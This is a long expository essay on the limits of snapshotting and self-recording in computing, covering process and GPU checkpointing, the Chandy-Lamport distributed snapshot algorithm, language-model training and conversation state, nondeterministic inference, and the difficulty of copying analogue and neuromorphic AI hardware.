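A process is a running program together with the memory it is using. The simplest way to take a snapshot is to have a second program stop the process, copy its memory and the processor's registers (the few values the processor is working on) to a file, and let it continue. To restore the process, the second program puts every value back where it was, and the process carries on with its next instruction.

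A process that tried to copy itself while running would have more trouble, because it would need a counter to track how much it had copied. The counter is part of the memory being copied and changes as the copying proceeds, so the copy would be out of date before it was complete.

AI programs do most of their work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and have their own memory. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, extended a widely used Linux snapshot tool to cover them. On Nvidia's GPUs it works like this:

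1. The tool blocks the program from giving the GPU new work, and waits for the work already under way to finish.
2. It suspends the parts of the program that run on the ordinary processor.
3. It copies the GPU's memory into the computer's main memory.
4. It writes the main memory to disk.

The wait in line 1 means the tool doesn't have to save a half-finished calculation from the GPU's internal registers, some of which are very hard for other software to read. In one test, the program was training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a single GPU and using 54 gigabytes of GPU memory. Saving took 77 seconds and restoring took 39. The restored program needed the same number and type of GPUs as before, and in 2025 the tool could not yet handle a job spread over several computers.

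Earlier tools logged every command that the program sent to the GPU and replayed the log to restore the GPU's state. Such a log records how to recreate the state, like the list of gates for preparing a quantum state again. Unlike a copy of the memory, it fails if some of the commands don't give the same result each time.

A snapshot file describes a process's present state exactly while the process is suspended, but describes a past state once the process resumes. Breuer's theorem allows the exact description because the copying program and the disk are not part of the process.

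### A network that records its own state

Computers in a network don't share a clock, so they can't all stop or record their states at the same instant. Chandy and Lamport's 1985 paper *Distributed Snapshots* gave an algorithm that lets a network record its own state without stopping. It compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds when the scene is too wide for one picture. The photographers have to piece together several pictures taken at slightly different times, and they can't stop the birds from moving.

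Their first example has two processes, $p$ and $q$, with one channel for messages from $p$ to $q$ and another for messages back. The processes pass a single token between them, so at any moment the token is in $p$, in $q$, or on its way through one of the channels. Recording the parts at different times can go wrong in two ways:

- Someone records $p$ while it has the token. Then $p$ sends the token, and someone records the channel with the token in it. The combined record shows two tokens.
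- Someone records the channel while it is empty. Then $p$ sends the token, and someone records $p$ without it. The combined record shows no token.

Chandy and Lamport prevent both errors with a marker, an extra message that has no effect on the program the network is running. Any process can start the recording, and more than one may do so. The rules are:

- When a process records its own state, it sends a marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
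- If a marker reaches a process that hasn't recorded its state, the process does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty.
- If a marker reaches a process that has already recorded its state, the process records that channel as containing whatever messages arrived through it after the process recorded itself and before the marker.

Suppose both processes start recording while the token is on its way to $q$:

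1. $p$ sends the token. It then records itself as having no token, and sends a marker after it.
2. Before the token arrives, $q$ records itself as having no token and sends a marker to $p$.
3. The token reaches $q$. Since $q$ has already recorded its own state, it counts the token as a message in the channel.
4. The marker from $p$ reaches $q$, which completes its record of that channel: one token.
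5. The marker from $q$ reaches $p$, which records the other channel as empty.

The combined record shows one token, in the channel from $p$ to $q$. If $p$ had recorded itself before sending the token, the marker would have travelled ahead of it, and the record would show the token in $p$. The record contains exactly one token whatever the timing, as long as the channels lose nothing and deliver messages in the order sent.

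### A recorded state that never existed

With one token, only one event can happen at a time, and the network passes through the state it records. When several events happen independently, the network may not pass through the recorded state. In Chandy and Lamport's second example, $p$ changes from state A to B when it sends a message $M$, and back to A when it receives a message. Similarly, $q$ changes from C to D when it sends a message $M'$.

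| Moment | $p$ | Channel to $q$ | $q$ | Channel to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | Empty | C | Empty |
| After $p$ sends $M$ | B | $M$ | C | Empty |
| After $q$ sends $M'$ | B | $M$ | D | $M'$ |
| After $p$ receives $M'$ | A | $M$ | D | Empty |
| **Recorded state** | A | Empty | D | $M'$ |

At the start, $p$ records its state as A and sends a marker, followed by $M$. The marker reaches $q$ only after all three events in the table. By then $q$ is in state D, so it records D, records the channel from $p$ as empty, and sends a marker back. Since $p$ has received $M'$ in the meantime, it records $M'$ as a message in the channel from $q$.

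The recorded state doesn't match any of the four states the network was actually in, but the network would have passed through it if $q$ had sent $M'$ before $p$ sent $M$. That order was possible because neither message depended on the other. From the recorded state, $p$ could still have sent $M$ and received $M'$, leading to the same final state.

Chandy and Lamport prove that this always works. An event is early if it happens in a process before that process records its own state, and late if it happens afterwards.

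1. Suppose a late event comes immediately before an early one. They must belong to different processes, because within a single process all early events come first.
2. The late event can't have sent a message that the early event received. A marker would have travelled ahead of that message, and the receiver would have recorded itself before the message arrived, which would make the receiving event late too.
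3. The two events are therefore independent, and swapping them doesn't change the state that follows.
4. Enough swaps put all the early events before all the late ones. The state between the two groups is the recorded state.

So the network could have reached the recorded state from its state when the recording began, and could have gone on from there to its state when the recording ended. The record can therefore serve as a checkpoint. A network restarted from it is in a state that the program allows, with no lost or duplicated messages, although it may then run differently from the original. The record can also be used to detect conditions that are permanent once they occur. If the recorded state is a deadlock, in which every process is waiting for another, then the network was deadlocked by the time the recording ended.

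Each process records itself and its incoming channels without an external observer, and the processes can share these pieces until each has the complete record. This record gives the complete state of the program that the network was running, but it leaves out the markers, the memory that stores the record, and the part of each process that does the recording. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Breuer's theorem or the counting argument.

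### What a training checkpoint contains

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step runs a batch of text through the model, works out in which direction and how strongly to change each weight, and makes the change. To resume a run exactly where it stopped, engineers have to save:

- the weights
- the optimiser's values. The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the weights, and a common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of the recent changes that the data suggested, and one of their squares
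- the state of the random-number generators, which determine such things as the order of the examples
- the position in the training data and the number of the current step.

According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), checkpointing is difficult partly because huge arrays of numbers have to be kept consistent with small objects such as random-number seeds. A run can continue without some of these items. If the optimiser's averages are missing, for example, Adam can restart them from zero, but the next steps will differ from those the original run would have taken.

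Engineers normally save a model's training state between steps, when its intermediate results are no longer needed. GPUs that train a model together usually finish each step together, so they can use the step number as a shared clock. Chandy and Lamport's network had no shared clock and needed markers instead.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, each weight takes 4 bytes in the precise form used in training, and Adam's two averages take another 4 bytes each:

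$$70 \times 10^9 \times (4 + 4 + 4) = 840 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 840 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same figure. Two thirds of the checkpoint consists of Adam's averages, which are used only during training. The finished model can store each weight in 2 bytes, for a total of 140 gigabytes. The seeds and the position in the data are tiny by comparison, but an exact restart requires them as well as the weights.

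### How large training runs save their state

Large training runs need checkpoints because hardware often fails. Stoyanov and colleagues cite the training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of them. At 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of that model would be almost 5 terabytes.

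Collecting all this in one place would be slow. In the run described in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), each training process wrote its own share of the optimiser's values to a separate file, and one process wrote the weights. Training resumed while the data was still going to disk. This cut the time for a checkpoint by a factor of more than ten and let the engineers save more often, so they lost less work with each failure. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes the same split and explains that the weights go into a single file so that the model is ready for use at any time.

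*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that training a model with 70 billion parameters has to pause for 30 to 60 seconds while a full checkpoint is saved, or for less than a second if the checkpoint is saved in the background. Because training continues during a background save, the model has already changed by the time the file is complete.

### Saving a running conversation

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but each conversation has its own state. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one at a time. For each token, every layer of the model calculates numbers called keys and values, which the model uses when processing later tokens. The server keeps these in a cache to avoid recalculating them. A separate routine, the sampler, picks each new token using the model's probabilities and often a random-number generator.

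A complete snapshot of a conversation consists of the weights, the tokens so far, the cache and the state of the sampler. The cache can be large. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes a number, each token adds about 330 kilobytes. A conversation of 10,000 tokens then has a cache of about 3.3 gigabytes.

In principle, the snapshot can leave out the cache, because the weights and the tokens determine it. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, build a system for running language models around this fact and prove that every cached value the system uses equals the one a fresh calculation from the same tokens would give. If the weights are already on the server, the snapshot of a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 21 kilobytes for the text and a few bytes for the sampler. But this requires a fresh calculation to give exactly the same numbers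 as the old one, which most systems for running language models don't guarantee.

### Why a restored run can take a different course

Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1,004, rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
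- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

GPUs keep more digits than this, but they add thousands of numbers at a time. To do so quickly, they split a long sum into parts, and the best split depends on how much other work there is. A server usually processes many users' requests in one batch, so the batch size can change the order of addition.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They had it always choose the most probable token, which removes any deliberate randomness, but still got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City". When the researchers replaced the GPU routines with ones that add numbers in the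 same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The calculation is deterministic for a given batch, but the other users' requests in the batch varied, and these are not part of one conversation's state. Even an exact snapshot of a single conversation may therefore not determine how the conversation will continue. An engineer who restored the entire server and sent it the same requests at the same times would have a better chance of reproducing the continuation.

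Most rounding differences are too small to change which token comes next, but a single changed token can alter the rest of the answer because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to the same requests, first running each request alone and then in varying batches. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but the answers rarely matched again after it.

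*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, explains that training also varies because many routines let separate parts of a GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek's engineers gave each part its own running total and combined the totals in a fixed order.

Restoring a run on different hardware can also change its results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that the same input can give different outputs when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes. The engineers who trained on AMD hardware could rearrange a checkpoint for a different number of processes. A run restored this way starts from the right numbers but may not continue as the original would have.

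To reproduce a run bit for bit, engineers have to fix how it calculates as well as its state. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a written "execution contract" for this purpose, which specifies details such as which routines to use, the number format for running totals, and the order of addition. In these systems, a program's logical state determines its next state only if the rules include such details.

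### What exact reproduction costs

Fixing the order of addition prevents GPUs from using some of their fastest methods. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters. The ordinary server took 26 seconds, a first reproducible version took 55, and an improved one took 42. The improved version took 61.5 per cent longer than the ordinary server, which lowers throughput by about 38 per cent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) overstates the reduction in throughput as 61.5 per cent.

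Later versions caused less slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34 per cent for SGLang, a program for running language models, with most results between 25 and 45 per cent. It also reports identical results from two complete training runs using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. According to *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, in the documentation for the training program verl, full reproducibility typically reduces throughput by 10 to 30 per cent, or considerably more if a second model provides the rewards. The documentation recommends the setting only for debugging, testing and research.

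Making one answer reproducible can also slow down other people's requests. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, and although only one needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, checks them in groups with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to the last matching token if there is a difference. More than half of the requests never had to go back, and requests that don't need reproducible answers can skip the check.

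DeepSeek's engineers rewrote much of the underlying software to make their routines reproducible, and they say these routines have minimal overhead.

Qin and colleagues tested two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, and found that settings labelled "deterministic" don't always produce exact agreement. In one test, which amounts to restoring a conversation from its text, they had a model generate an answer, gave the same tokens to a fresh copy of the program, and compared the raw scores from which the sampler picks each token. With a Llama model in SGLang's deterministic mode, only 3 of 384 comparisons matched exactly when the program used one of its routines for calculating attention, but all 384 matched when it used another. With a small model from Google's Gemma family, the deterministic modes of both programs showed differences in every kind of test.

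In these comparisons, a difference in the last bit of one score counts as a mismatch even if the chosen token is the same. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's reproducible modes, but was slower than both programs in their ordinary modes. Its proof covers a fixed model on a single GPU and assumes that some other software is correct. Qin and colleagues point out that the proof also doesn't establish that the answers are right, since a program that always returned zeros would be reproducible.

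### What makes snapshots possible

A checkpoint contains only logical state. A restored machine has the same bits as before but not the same microstate, and engineers design the circuits so that the difference doesn't affect the result. (Some analogue AI hardware lacks this protection, and its state is hard to copy.)

An 840-gigabyte checkpoint is also stored on disks that are not part of the state it saves. Each new checkpoint therefore leaves out all the earlier ones, which avoids the doubling that occurs when a log copies itself. The minimum heat that storing the bits must release is negligible. A computer can save a snapshot of its memory on its own disk, but that snapshot doesn't cover the whole computer. Including the contents of a full disk would require a second disk.

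Unless the system's state stops changing during the copy, the copy describes a past moment. Training continues while the file is being written, so the finished file records an earlier state. Breuer's theorem doesn't cover records of past states. The delay hardly matters for recovering from a failure, because the aim is to return to an earlier state.

### Having a snapshot and knowing what is in it

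An AI model that can access its own checkpoint has a complete record of its weights, in the sense that it can reach the file on disk. But it may know no more about them than Wolpert's scientist knew about the tree in the encrypted video. The model also uses its weights in every calculation it makes, but that doesn't mean it can report them.

Suppose the model tried to read the file. With 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, the file holds

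$$70 \times 10^9 \times 16 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}.$$

A model's context is the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model with a context of a million tokens. If the vocabulary has about 131,000 different tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, so the full context holds at most about $1.7 \times 10^7$ bits. The weights are about 66,000 times too large to fit. In practice the gap would be wider, because ordinary text takes several tokens to write a single number.

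The model could read the file in 66,000 portions, since its weights don't change while it is in use. It would have to drop each portion before reading the next, keeping only notes that fit in its context. This would be enough to learn many facts about the weights, such as their average or the value of any one of them, just as the 20-bit counter gave the exact number of 1s in its world. The model could also have an ordinary program check the file against a reference copy. Neither method would put all the weights in the model's context at once.

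Reading the cache is even harder, because reading adds to it. In the 80-layer model above, the cached values for one token come to about 2.6 million bits. Reading these as text would take about 154,000 tokens, each of which would add another 2.6 million bits, so the unread part of the cache would keep growing. After a million tokens, the cache would be about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights.

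The tokens themselves are a much shorter description of the same cache, and the model already has them in its context. Together with the weights, they determine every cached value. But finding a particular value requires calculating it, and the model can't do this for its whole cache by reading and writing tokens, because every token it used would enlarge the cache it was describing.

Engineers are in a better position because they can work outside the model, with as much storage as they like. To learn what a model will do, they usually restore the snapshot on another machine and give it a question, rather than read its weights. If they have also fixed the order of addition, the answer is exactly what the original would have given to the same question in the same state. If they then gave the original this answer as a forecast of its own behaviour, it would have an input that the copy never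 had, and might answer differently.

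## AI on analogue hardware that cannot be copied exactly

A digital checkpoint works on a second machine because both machines treat a stored bit the same way, despite small physical differences between their circuits. Analogue hardware represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a current, so these differences can change the result of a calculation.

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for a network that learns to work on one particular analogue device and whose knowledge is lost when the device fails. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton argued that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing so that the same model can run on any of them. A machine that learns could give up this portability and run on very low-power analogue circuits, provided its learning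 method can exploit a circuit's quirks without a good model of them.

Equilibrium propagation, described in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), trains an analogue circuit by running it twice. The circuit first settles with its outputs free, then settles again while a weak force nudges the outputs towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to how the voltage across its component differed between the two runs, so nobody has to know how that component departs from its design.

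### Why the learned values fit one device

Suppose the amplifier on chip A gives results 3 per cent too high. Training on chip A lowers the weights by about 3 per cent, which cancels the error. If the amplifier on chip B gives results 2 per cent too low, the same weights produce results about 5 per cent too low there, compared with 2 per cent for the uncorrected weights.

Let the two chips have independent errors $e_A$ and $e_B$, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

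1. Training on chip A adds a correction of $-e_A$. The mean squared error on chip A falls from $\sigma^2$ to 0.
2. On chip B the error becomes $e_B - e_A$. Its mean square is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$, where it would have been $\sigma^2$ without the correction.

The correction therefore worsens results on another chip by as much as it improves them on the chip it was made for. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026) derives the same equality for small manufacturing errors in networks that calculate with light. In its simulations, training one set of values for a range of possible errors gave better results on new chips.

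### Reading a phase-change cell

Many analogue AI chips calculate where they store their weights, an approach called in-memory computing. Each weight is the conductance of a memory cell, or how easily current passes through it. The cells form a grid with a voltage on each row, and each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times its row's voltage. The currents add up along each column, and a converter turns the total into a digital number. A column with cells of 20 and 40 microsiemens, on rows at 0.1 and 0.05 volts, carries 2 + 2 = 4 microamps. To read a single weight, an engineer can put a voltage on its row alone.

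In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) built cells from a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when disordered. A short, strong pulse of current melts a spot, which cools into the disordered form, and a further pulse can recrystallise part of it. The size of the spot sets the conductance. The researchers repeatedly wrote and checked each cell until it was within 2 per cent of its target.

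The value they wrote does not stay still:

- It fluctuates at random. If the fluctuations were independent, averaging four readings would halve the error, so ten more bits of precision would take about a million readings. In these cells much of the noise is slow, which makes averaging less effective.
- It drifts downwards. The usual formula is $G(t) = G_0 (t/t_0)^{-\nu}$. In one version of the new cell the typical $\nu$ was 0.006, which means a loss of about 7 per cent between one second and one day after writing. For some states, ordinary cells have a $\nu$ up to 20 times higher than the new design.
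- It depends on temperature. From the measured energies, warming a strongly disordered cell from 25 to 35 °C should raise its conductance by about 13 per cent. Without the thin carbon layer that Syed and colleagues added, the figure would be about 44 per cent.

Reading disturbs the cell much less than any of this. A read at 0.1 volts passes 5 microamps through a 50-microsiemens cell, and melting starts at about 90 microamps. Reading disturbs an ordinary memory chip more, because it erases the cell being read.

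In a test with a grid of 10 by 8 cells, complete calculations reached just over five effective bits of precision, which is about as accurate as rounding each result to one of 32 levels. Syed and colleagues say comparable hardware typically reaches three to four bits.

*Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) compares four ways of working out a weight from a chip's outputs, such as activating every row except one. These methods can give different values for the same cell because neighbouring cells interfere and current leaks. A single list of conductances, however precise, is therefore an incomplete description of what the chip does.

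### BrainScaleS-2

BrainScaleS-2 is a chip that imitates networks of nerve cells with analogue circuits. Its predecessor stored settings as analogue charges, which came out slightly different each time. According to *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023), the designers went back to digital storage for the second generation and made the settings far more accurate.

The weights on BrainScaleS-2 are ordinary bits, six for the size and one for the sign, so anyone can copy them exactly. The calculation is still analogue. *Beyond Noise* (Summ, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weight sets the strength of a current, the input sets how long the current flows, and the product of the two is an electric charge. A weight of 20 and an input of 5 give 100 units of charge. Each artificial neuron collects the charge from all its connections, and an 8-bit converter reads the result. Two neurons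 with identical weights can give different results because no two circuits are manufactured exactly alike.

Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, showed how closely learned weights fit these differences. They trained an early version of the chip to play a simple form of the video game Pong, in which 32 neurons each stood for one position of the paddle. After training, the chip aimed well enough to catch the ball from 85 per cent of positions. They then kept the weights but shuffled which physical neuron did which job, as if they had moved the network to a chip with different flaws. The figure fell to 47 per cent, then rose to 81 per cent after another 50,000 rounds of learning, which take about 25 seconds.

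The old weights were a poor fit, but the network still did much better than chance. The experimenters had not calibrated the neurons individually for this test, which probably made the drop larger. The settings for the learning process, such as its speed, worked on all three chips they tried. A new chip could learn the skill again from a recipe, much as a quantum computer can prepare a state again from a list of gates, although the chip would end up with different weights.

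The chip also relied on noise to learn. In a software version without noise, the network never tried new moves and stayed at chance level. Copying the weights and circuit properties into a noiseless simulation would therefore have left out something the learning depended on.

When Summ and colleagues warmed a chip from 40 to 90 °C with a heat gun, its neurons' errors changed by different amounts and in different directions. One neuron's large error at 40 °C shrank but did not disappear. A single correction factor can't fix this, but recalibrating the chip near its operating temperature helps considerably. A saved calibration is therefore incomplete without the temperature at which it was made.

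### How much accuracy a move costs

An early result on real hardware comes from *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), in which a network trained in software to recognise handwritten digits ran on the first BrainScaleS system. More recently, Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated what happens one day after someone writes a finished model into resistive memory cells and reads them with 6-bit converters. They tested an image model, ViT-B/16, and a language model, Phi-4. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

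| Network | Before the move | After it | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, software to BrainScaleS | 97 | 72 | 95 (more training on the hardware) |
| ViT-B/16, simulated cells | 84.5 | 37.4 | 82.9 (no retraining) |
| Phi-4, simulated cells | 74.4 | 27.0 | 72.2 (no retraining) |

*LCAP* (2026) reports on a light-based network transferred from an ideal model to 30 previously unseen chips. Average accuracy was 80.4 per cent, and the worst chip's was 60.2 per cent. Applying one correction to all the chips raised the average to 92.7 per cent, and using 32 test inputs per chip raised it to 93.4 per cent. Most of the loss came from ways in which all the chips differed from the ideal model, and very little came from differences between the chips.

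Inexact copying hardly affects the results on some analogue chips. The network in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) gave only slightly different results on five randomly chosen chips. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) found that errors of up to about 15 per cent in the transferred weights made little difference on an easy task with two categories.

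These networks are a weak test of Hinton's case because most began as digital models or were trained with transfer in mind, and whoever wrote the weights still has the originals. *CiMBA* (2025) describes analogue hardware for reading DNA sequences, where one network lost more than 7 per cent of its accuracy to drift. Rewriting the cells from the stored weights corrects this. A network that learned its weights on the device has no such copy. The Pong experiment comes closer to that situation, and there the loss was large but quick to repair.

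### Copying the function without the state

Karfakis and Gupta improve a copy by storing combinations of the weights instead of the weights themselves. The largest weight in an array sets the scale for all the others, so one very large weight squeezes the rest into a small part of the cells' range, where errors matter more. A simplified version with two weights, $a$ and $b$, stores $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. If the weights are 8 and 0, the array holds about 5.7 and 5.7, which lowers the largest value. Digital circuits undo the mixing afterwards, so the network would calculate exactly what it did before if the components were perfect. With real components, its results are still much closer to the original network's than those from an array that holds the original weights.

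If nobody can read the weights, a second network (the student) can still learn to give the same outputs as the first (the teacher), which is called distillation. Noema, reporting on a lecture by Hinton, describes this as slow and painful teaching from one generation of hardware to the next. The time it takes depends on what the student has to learn. An analogue language model with 70 billion weights, each good to five bits, would hold $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ bits in its weights. Each token it produces reveals at most about 17 bits, so a student that sees only the tokens would need at least 20 billion of them to determine every weight. But the student only needs weights that produce similar answers on its own hardware, and the teacher's weights are suited to different hardware.

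Distillation can't guarantee that the copy will always behave like the original. By Moore's second theorem, two machines that agree in every test so far may still differ in the next one. An engineer can avoid this problem with a digital model by copying its checkpoint bit for bit and fixing how the machine calculates.

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose manufacturing many copies of a trained network. A factory would build the network permanently into an object such as a block of patterned glass, and a programmable part could correct for differences between copies. The programmable analogue grids they review hold fewer than 100 million weights per chip, compared with about a trillion in the largest digital models.

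### Robots

A robot's behaviour depends on its body as well as its controller. Suppose worn gears give a robot arm half a degree of play, and the controller has learned to turn half a degree further to compensate. On a new robot with tight gears and a 60-centimetre arm, the same controller would miss its target by about 5 millimetres. This is the same problem as with chips A and B, and it arises even if the controller is entirely digital.

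The controller may be easier to reproduce than the gears. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) compares about 35,000 connections in analogue controllers with the equations that describe them, and finds that the equations describe most of them with very small errors. An engineer can measure the wear on a set of gears but can't write it into another set as one writes a number into memory. The grease also stiffens in the cold, so the same gears behave differently at different temperatures.

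The robot's movement also depends on what it touches. If the arm is holding a wet cup, whether the cup slips depends on the film of water between them. A complete record of the robot would leave out the cup, and a robot restored from that record would close its hand on nothing. Continuing the same movement would require restoring the cup and the water too. *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026) gives a modest real example. BrainScaleS-2 takes in raw sound signals, works out the direction of the sound and produces control signals for a motor. Replaying such a run would require a recording of the sound as well as the state of the chip.

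### Which obstacles are permanent

Drift, temperature and differences between chips are engineering problems. In the past few years, people have measured them, corrected for them and designed better cells. Restoring a robot's worn gears is much less practical, but no law of physics forbids making a gear to the measured shape.

Better engineering cannot overcome the lack of storage or the no-cloning theorem, so no chip's microstate can be copied exactly. This doesn't matter for a digital chip, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the microstate.

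Ulmann and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a perfect copy of an analogue machine needs every decimal place of every conductance, even though the machine's behaviour depends slightly on them. An ideal machine that used real numbers with unlimited precision could solve problems that no digital computer can, but once it has to tolerate small disturbances, it has exactly the power of an ordinary digital computer. Real devices always have small disturbances. If a device's behaviour is robust to them, a copy with enough digits will behave the same way; if it isn't, even the original won't repeat its own behaviour. A copy should therefore be judged by whether it differs from the original by more than the original differs from itself on a second run.

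This test can still be hard to pass, because a network that feeds its outputs back into itself may amplify small differences. A copy could then share the original's general habits but soon diverge from its specific sequence of actions.

### Can such a system record itself?

The BrainScaleS-2 chip can already measure part of itself. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes how small digital processors on the chip measure its analogue neurons and adjust their settings within about half a minute. The chip can produce these calibration results without an outside computer, and the software can save them to disk as a record of part of the chip.

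This is arguably not self-recording, because the record is approximate, soon goes out of date, and doesn't cover the instruments that made it. The processors can calibrate the neurons only if certain reference voltages are already correct, and something else has to check those voltages. Fields and colleagues' argument about measuring standards applies here. Storage is also a problem, since a full record of an array of cells, at five bits each, would fill another array of the same size, or five times as many one-bit cells.

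But most of these difficulties also apply to measuring the device from outside. An engineer with a voltmeter faces the same noise and drift, and also has to trust a reference voltage. The engineer's advantages are spare storage and a second instrument to check the first, which an external observer of a digital machine also has.

Knowledge is mortal in Hinton's sense if it doesn't work on other hardware, so a system could have an excellent record of its own weights that was useless anywhere else. Being mortal therefore doesn't seem to prevent a computer from recording itself. If it has enough storage, it can record the values that its behaviour depends on, about as precisely as its behaviour depends on them. The record may survive on a disk after the device fails, but no remaining machine would be able to use it.

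## What the physical limits add to the diagonal arguments

Noise and drift limit how well an analogue device can record itself, but neither appears in the proof about the lamp machine, which needs only a switch that reverses the forecast. Limits on self-recording rest on quite different premises, and what removes one of them may do nothing for another:

| Limit | Premise that does the work | What removes or loosens it |
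|---|---|---|
| A record smaller than the memory it describes | Counting | Outside storage, a coarser description, or memory known to be blank |
| The microstate of a gram of silicon | Counting | A coarser description, such as the temperature |
| The lamp machine's forecast | Negating one's own output | An outside forecaster who keeps the forecast secret |
| An observer that tests all its own properties | Negating one's own output | A second observer |
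| Breuer's theorem | Something can change while the observer's part stays the same | A known correlation, an outside observer, a past state, or a coarser description |
| Moore's machine | Dynamics: every first key merges two states | A second machine in the same starting state, or a look inside |
| A self-model tested only by experiment | The same observations always fit a larger system too | Inspection from outside |
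| The particle observer's half-limit | Dynamics: interactions preserve the Poisson bracket | A fully known probe, or a measurement that nobody has to repeat |
| The Landauer bound | Heat | Blank memory, which postpones the cost |
| The no-cloning theorem | Quantum linearity | A recipe for the state, or tolerated error |
| Finding the state of a single quantum system | Quantum linearity | Many systems in the same state, or tolerated error |
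| A process that copies its own memory while running | Dynamics: copying changes the memory | A pause and outside storage |
| A copy of analogue weights | Dynamics: noise and drift | Tolerated error |

Some writers nevertheless see one logical result behind such limits. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky discusses the liar paradox, Gödel's theorem and Turing's halting theorem, and concludes that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties". The physicists Asher Peres and Wojciech Zurek wrote in 1982 that quantum theory's inability to describe measurement completely is a logical necessity, much like Gödel's result. Szangolies quotes them in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) and tries to derive quantum uncertainty from a diagonal argument. Aerts thinks physicists must either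 treat observation as different from every other process, or include it in their theory and accept that some statements are undecidable.

This position is only as strong as the match between the physical theorems and the diagonal argument, which anyone can check.

### The scheme of Lawvere and Yanofsky

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere published a single pattern that covers Cantor's theorem, Gödel's theorem and several paradoxes. He used category theory, an abstract language for objects and the maps between them. Yanofsky restates the pattern with ordinary sets and functions. It needs:

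- a set $T$ of things
- a set $Y$ of values, such as "yes" and "no"
- a table $f$ that gives a value $f(s,t)$ for every pair of things, with $s$ as the row and $t$ as the column
- a rule $\alpha$ that turns every value into a different one.

Whatever the table contains, some way of assigning values to things matches none of its columns:

1. Pair each thing $t$ with itself, and look up $f(t,t)$.
2. Change that value with $\alpha$. This gives a new assignment, $g(t) = \alpha(f(t,t))$.
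3. Suppose $g$ matched column $c$, so that $g(s) = f(s,c)$ for every $s$.
4. Set $s = c$. Line 3 gives $g(c) = f(c,c)$, but line 2 gives $g(c) = \alpha(f(c,c))$. So $\alpha$ would have to leave the value $f(c,c)$ as it was, which it never does.

Aerts's observers fit this scheme if $T$ is the set of states an observer can be in, and $f(s,t)$ is the answer an observer in state $t$ gives when it examines a system in state $s$. The rule $\alpha$ swaps "yes" and "no". With three states, the table might look like this:

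| State examined | Observer in state 1 | Observer in state 2 | Observer in state 3 | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |

The last column reverses each answer on the diagonal. It describes the property of answering "no" when examining oneself, which state 2 has and the other two states lack. No state of this observer tests for that property correctly in all three rows.

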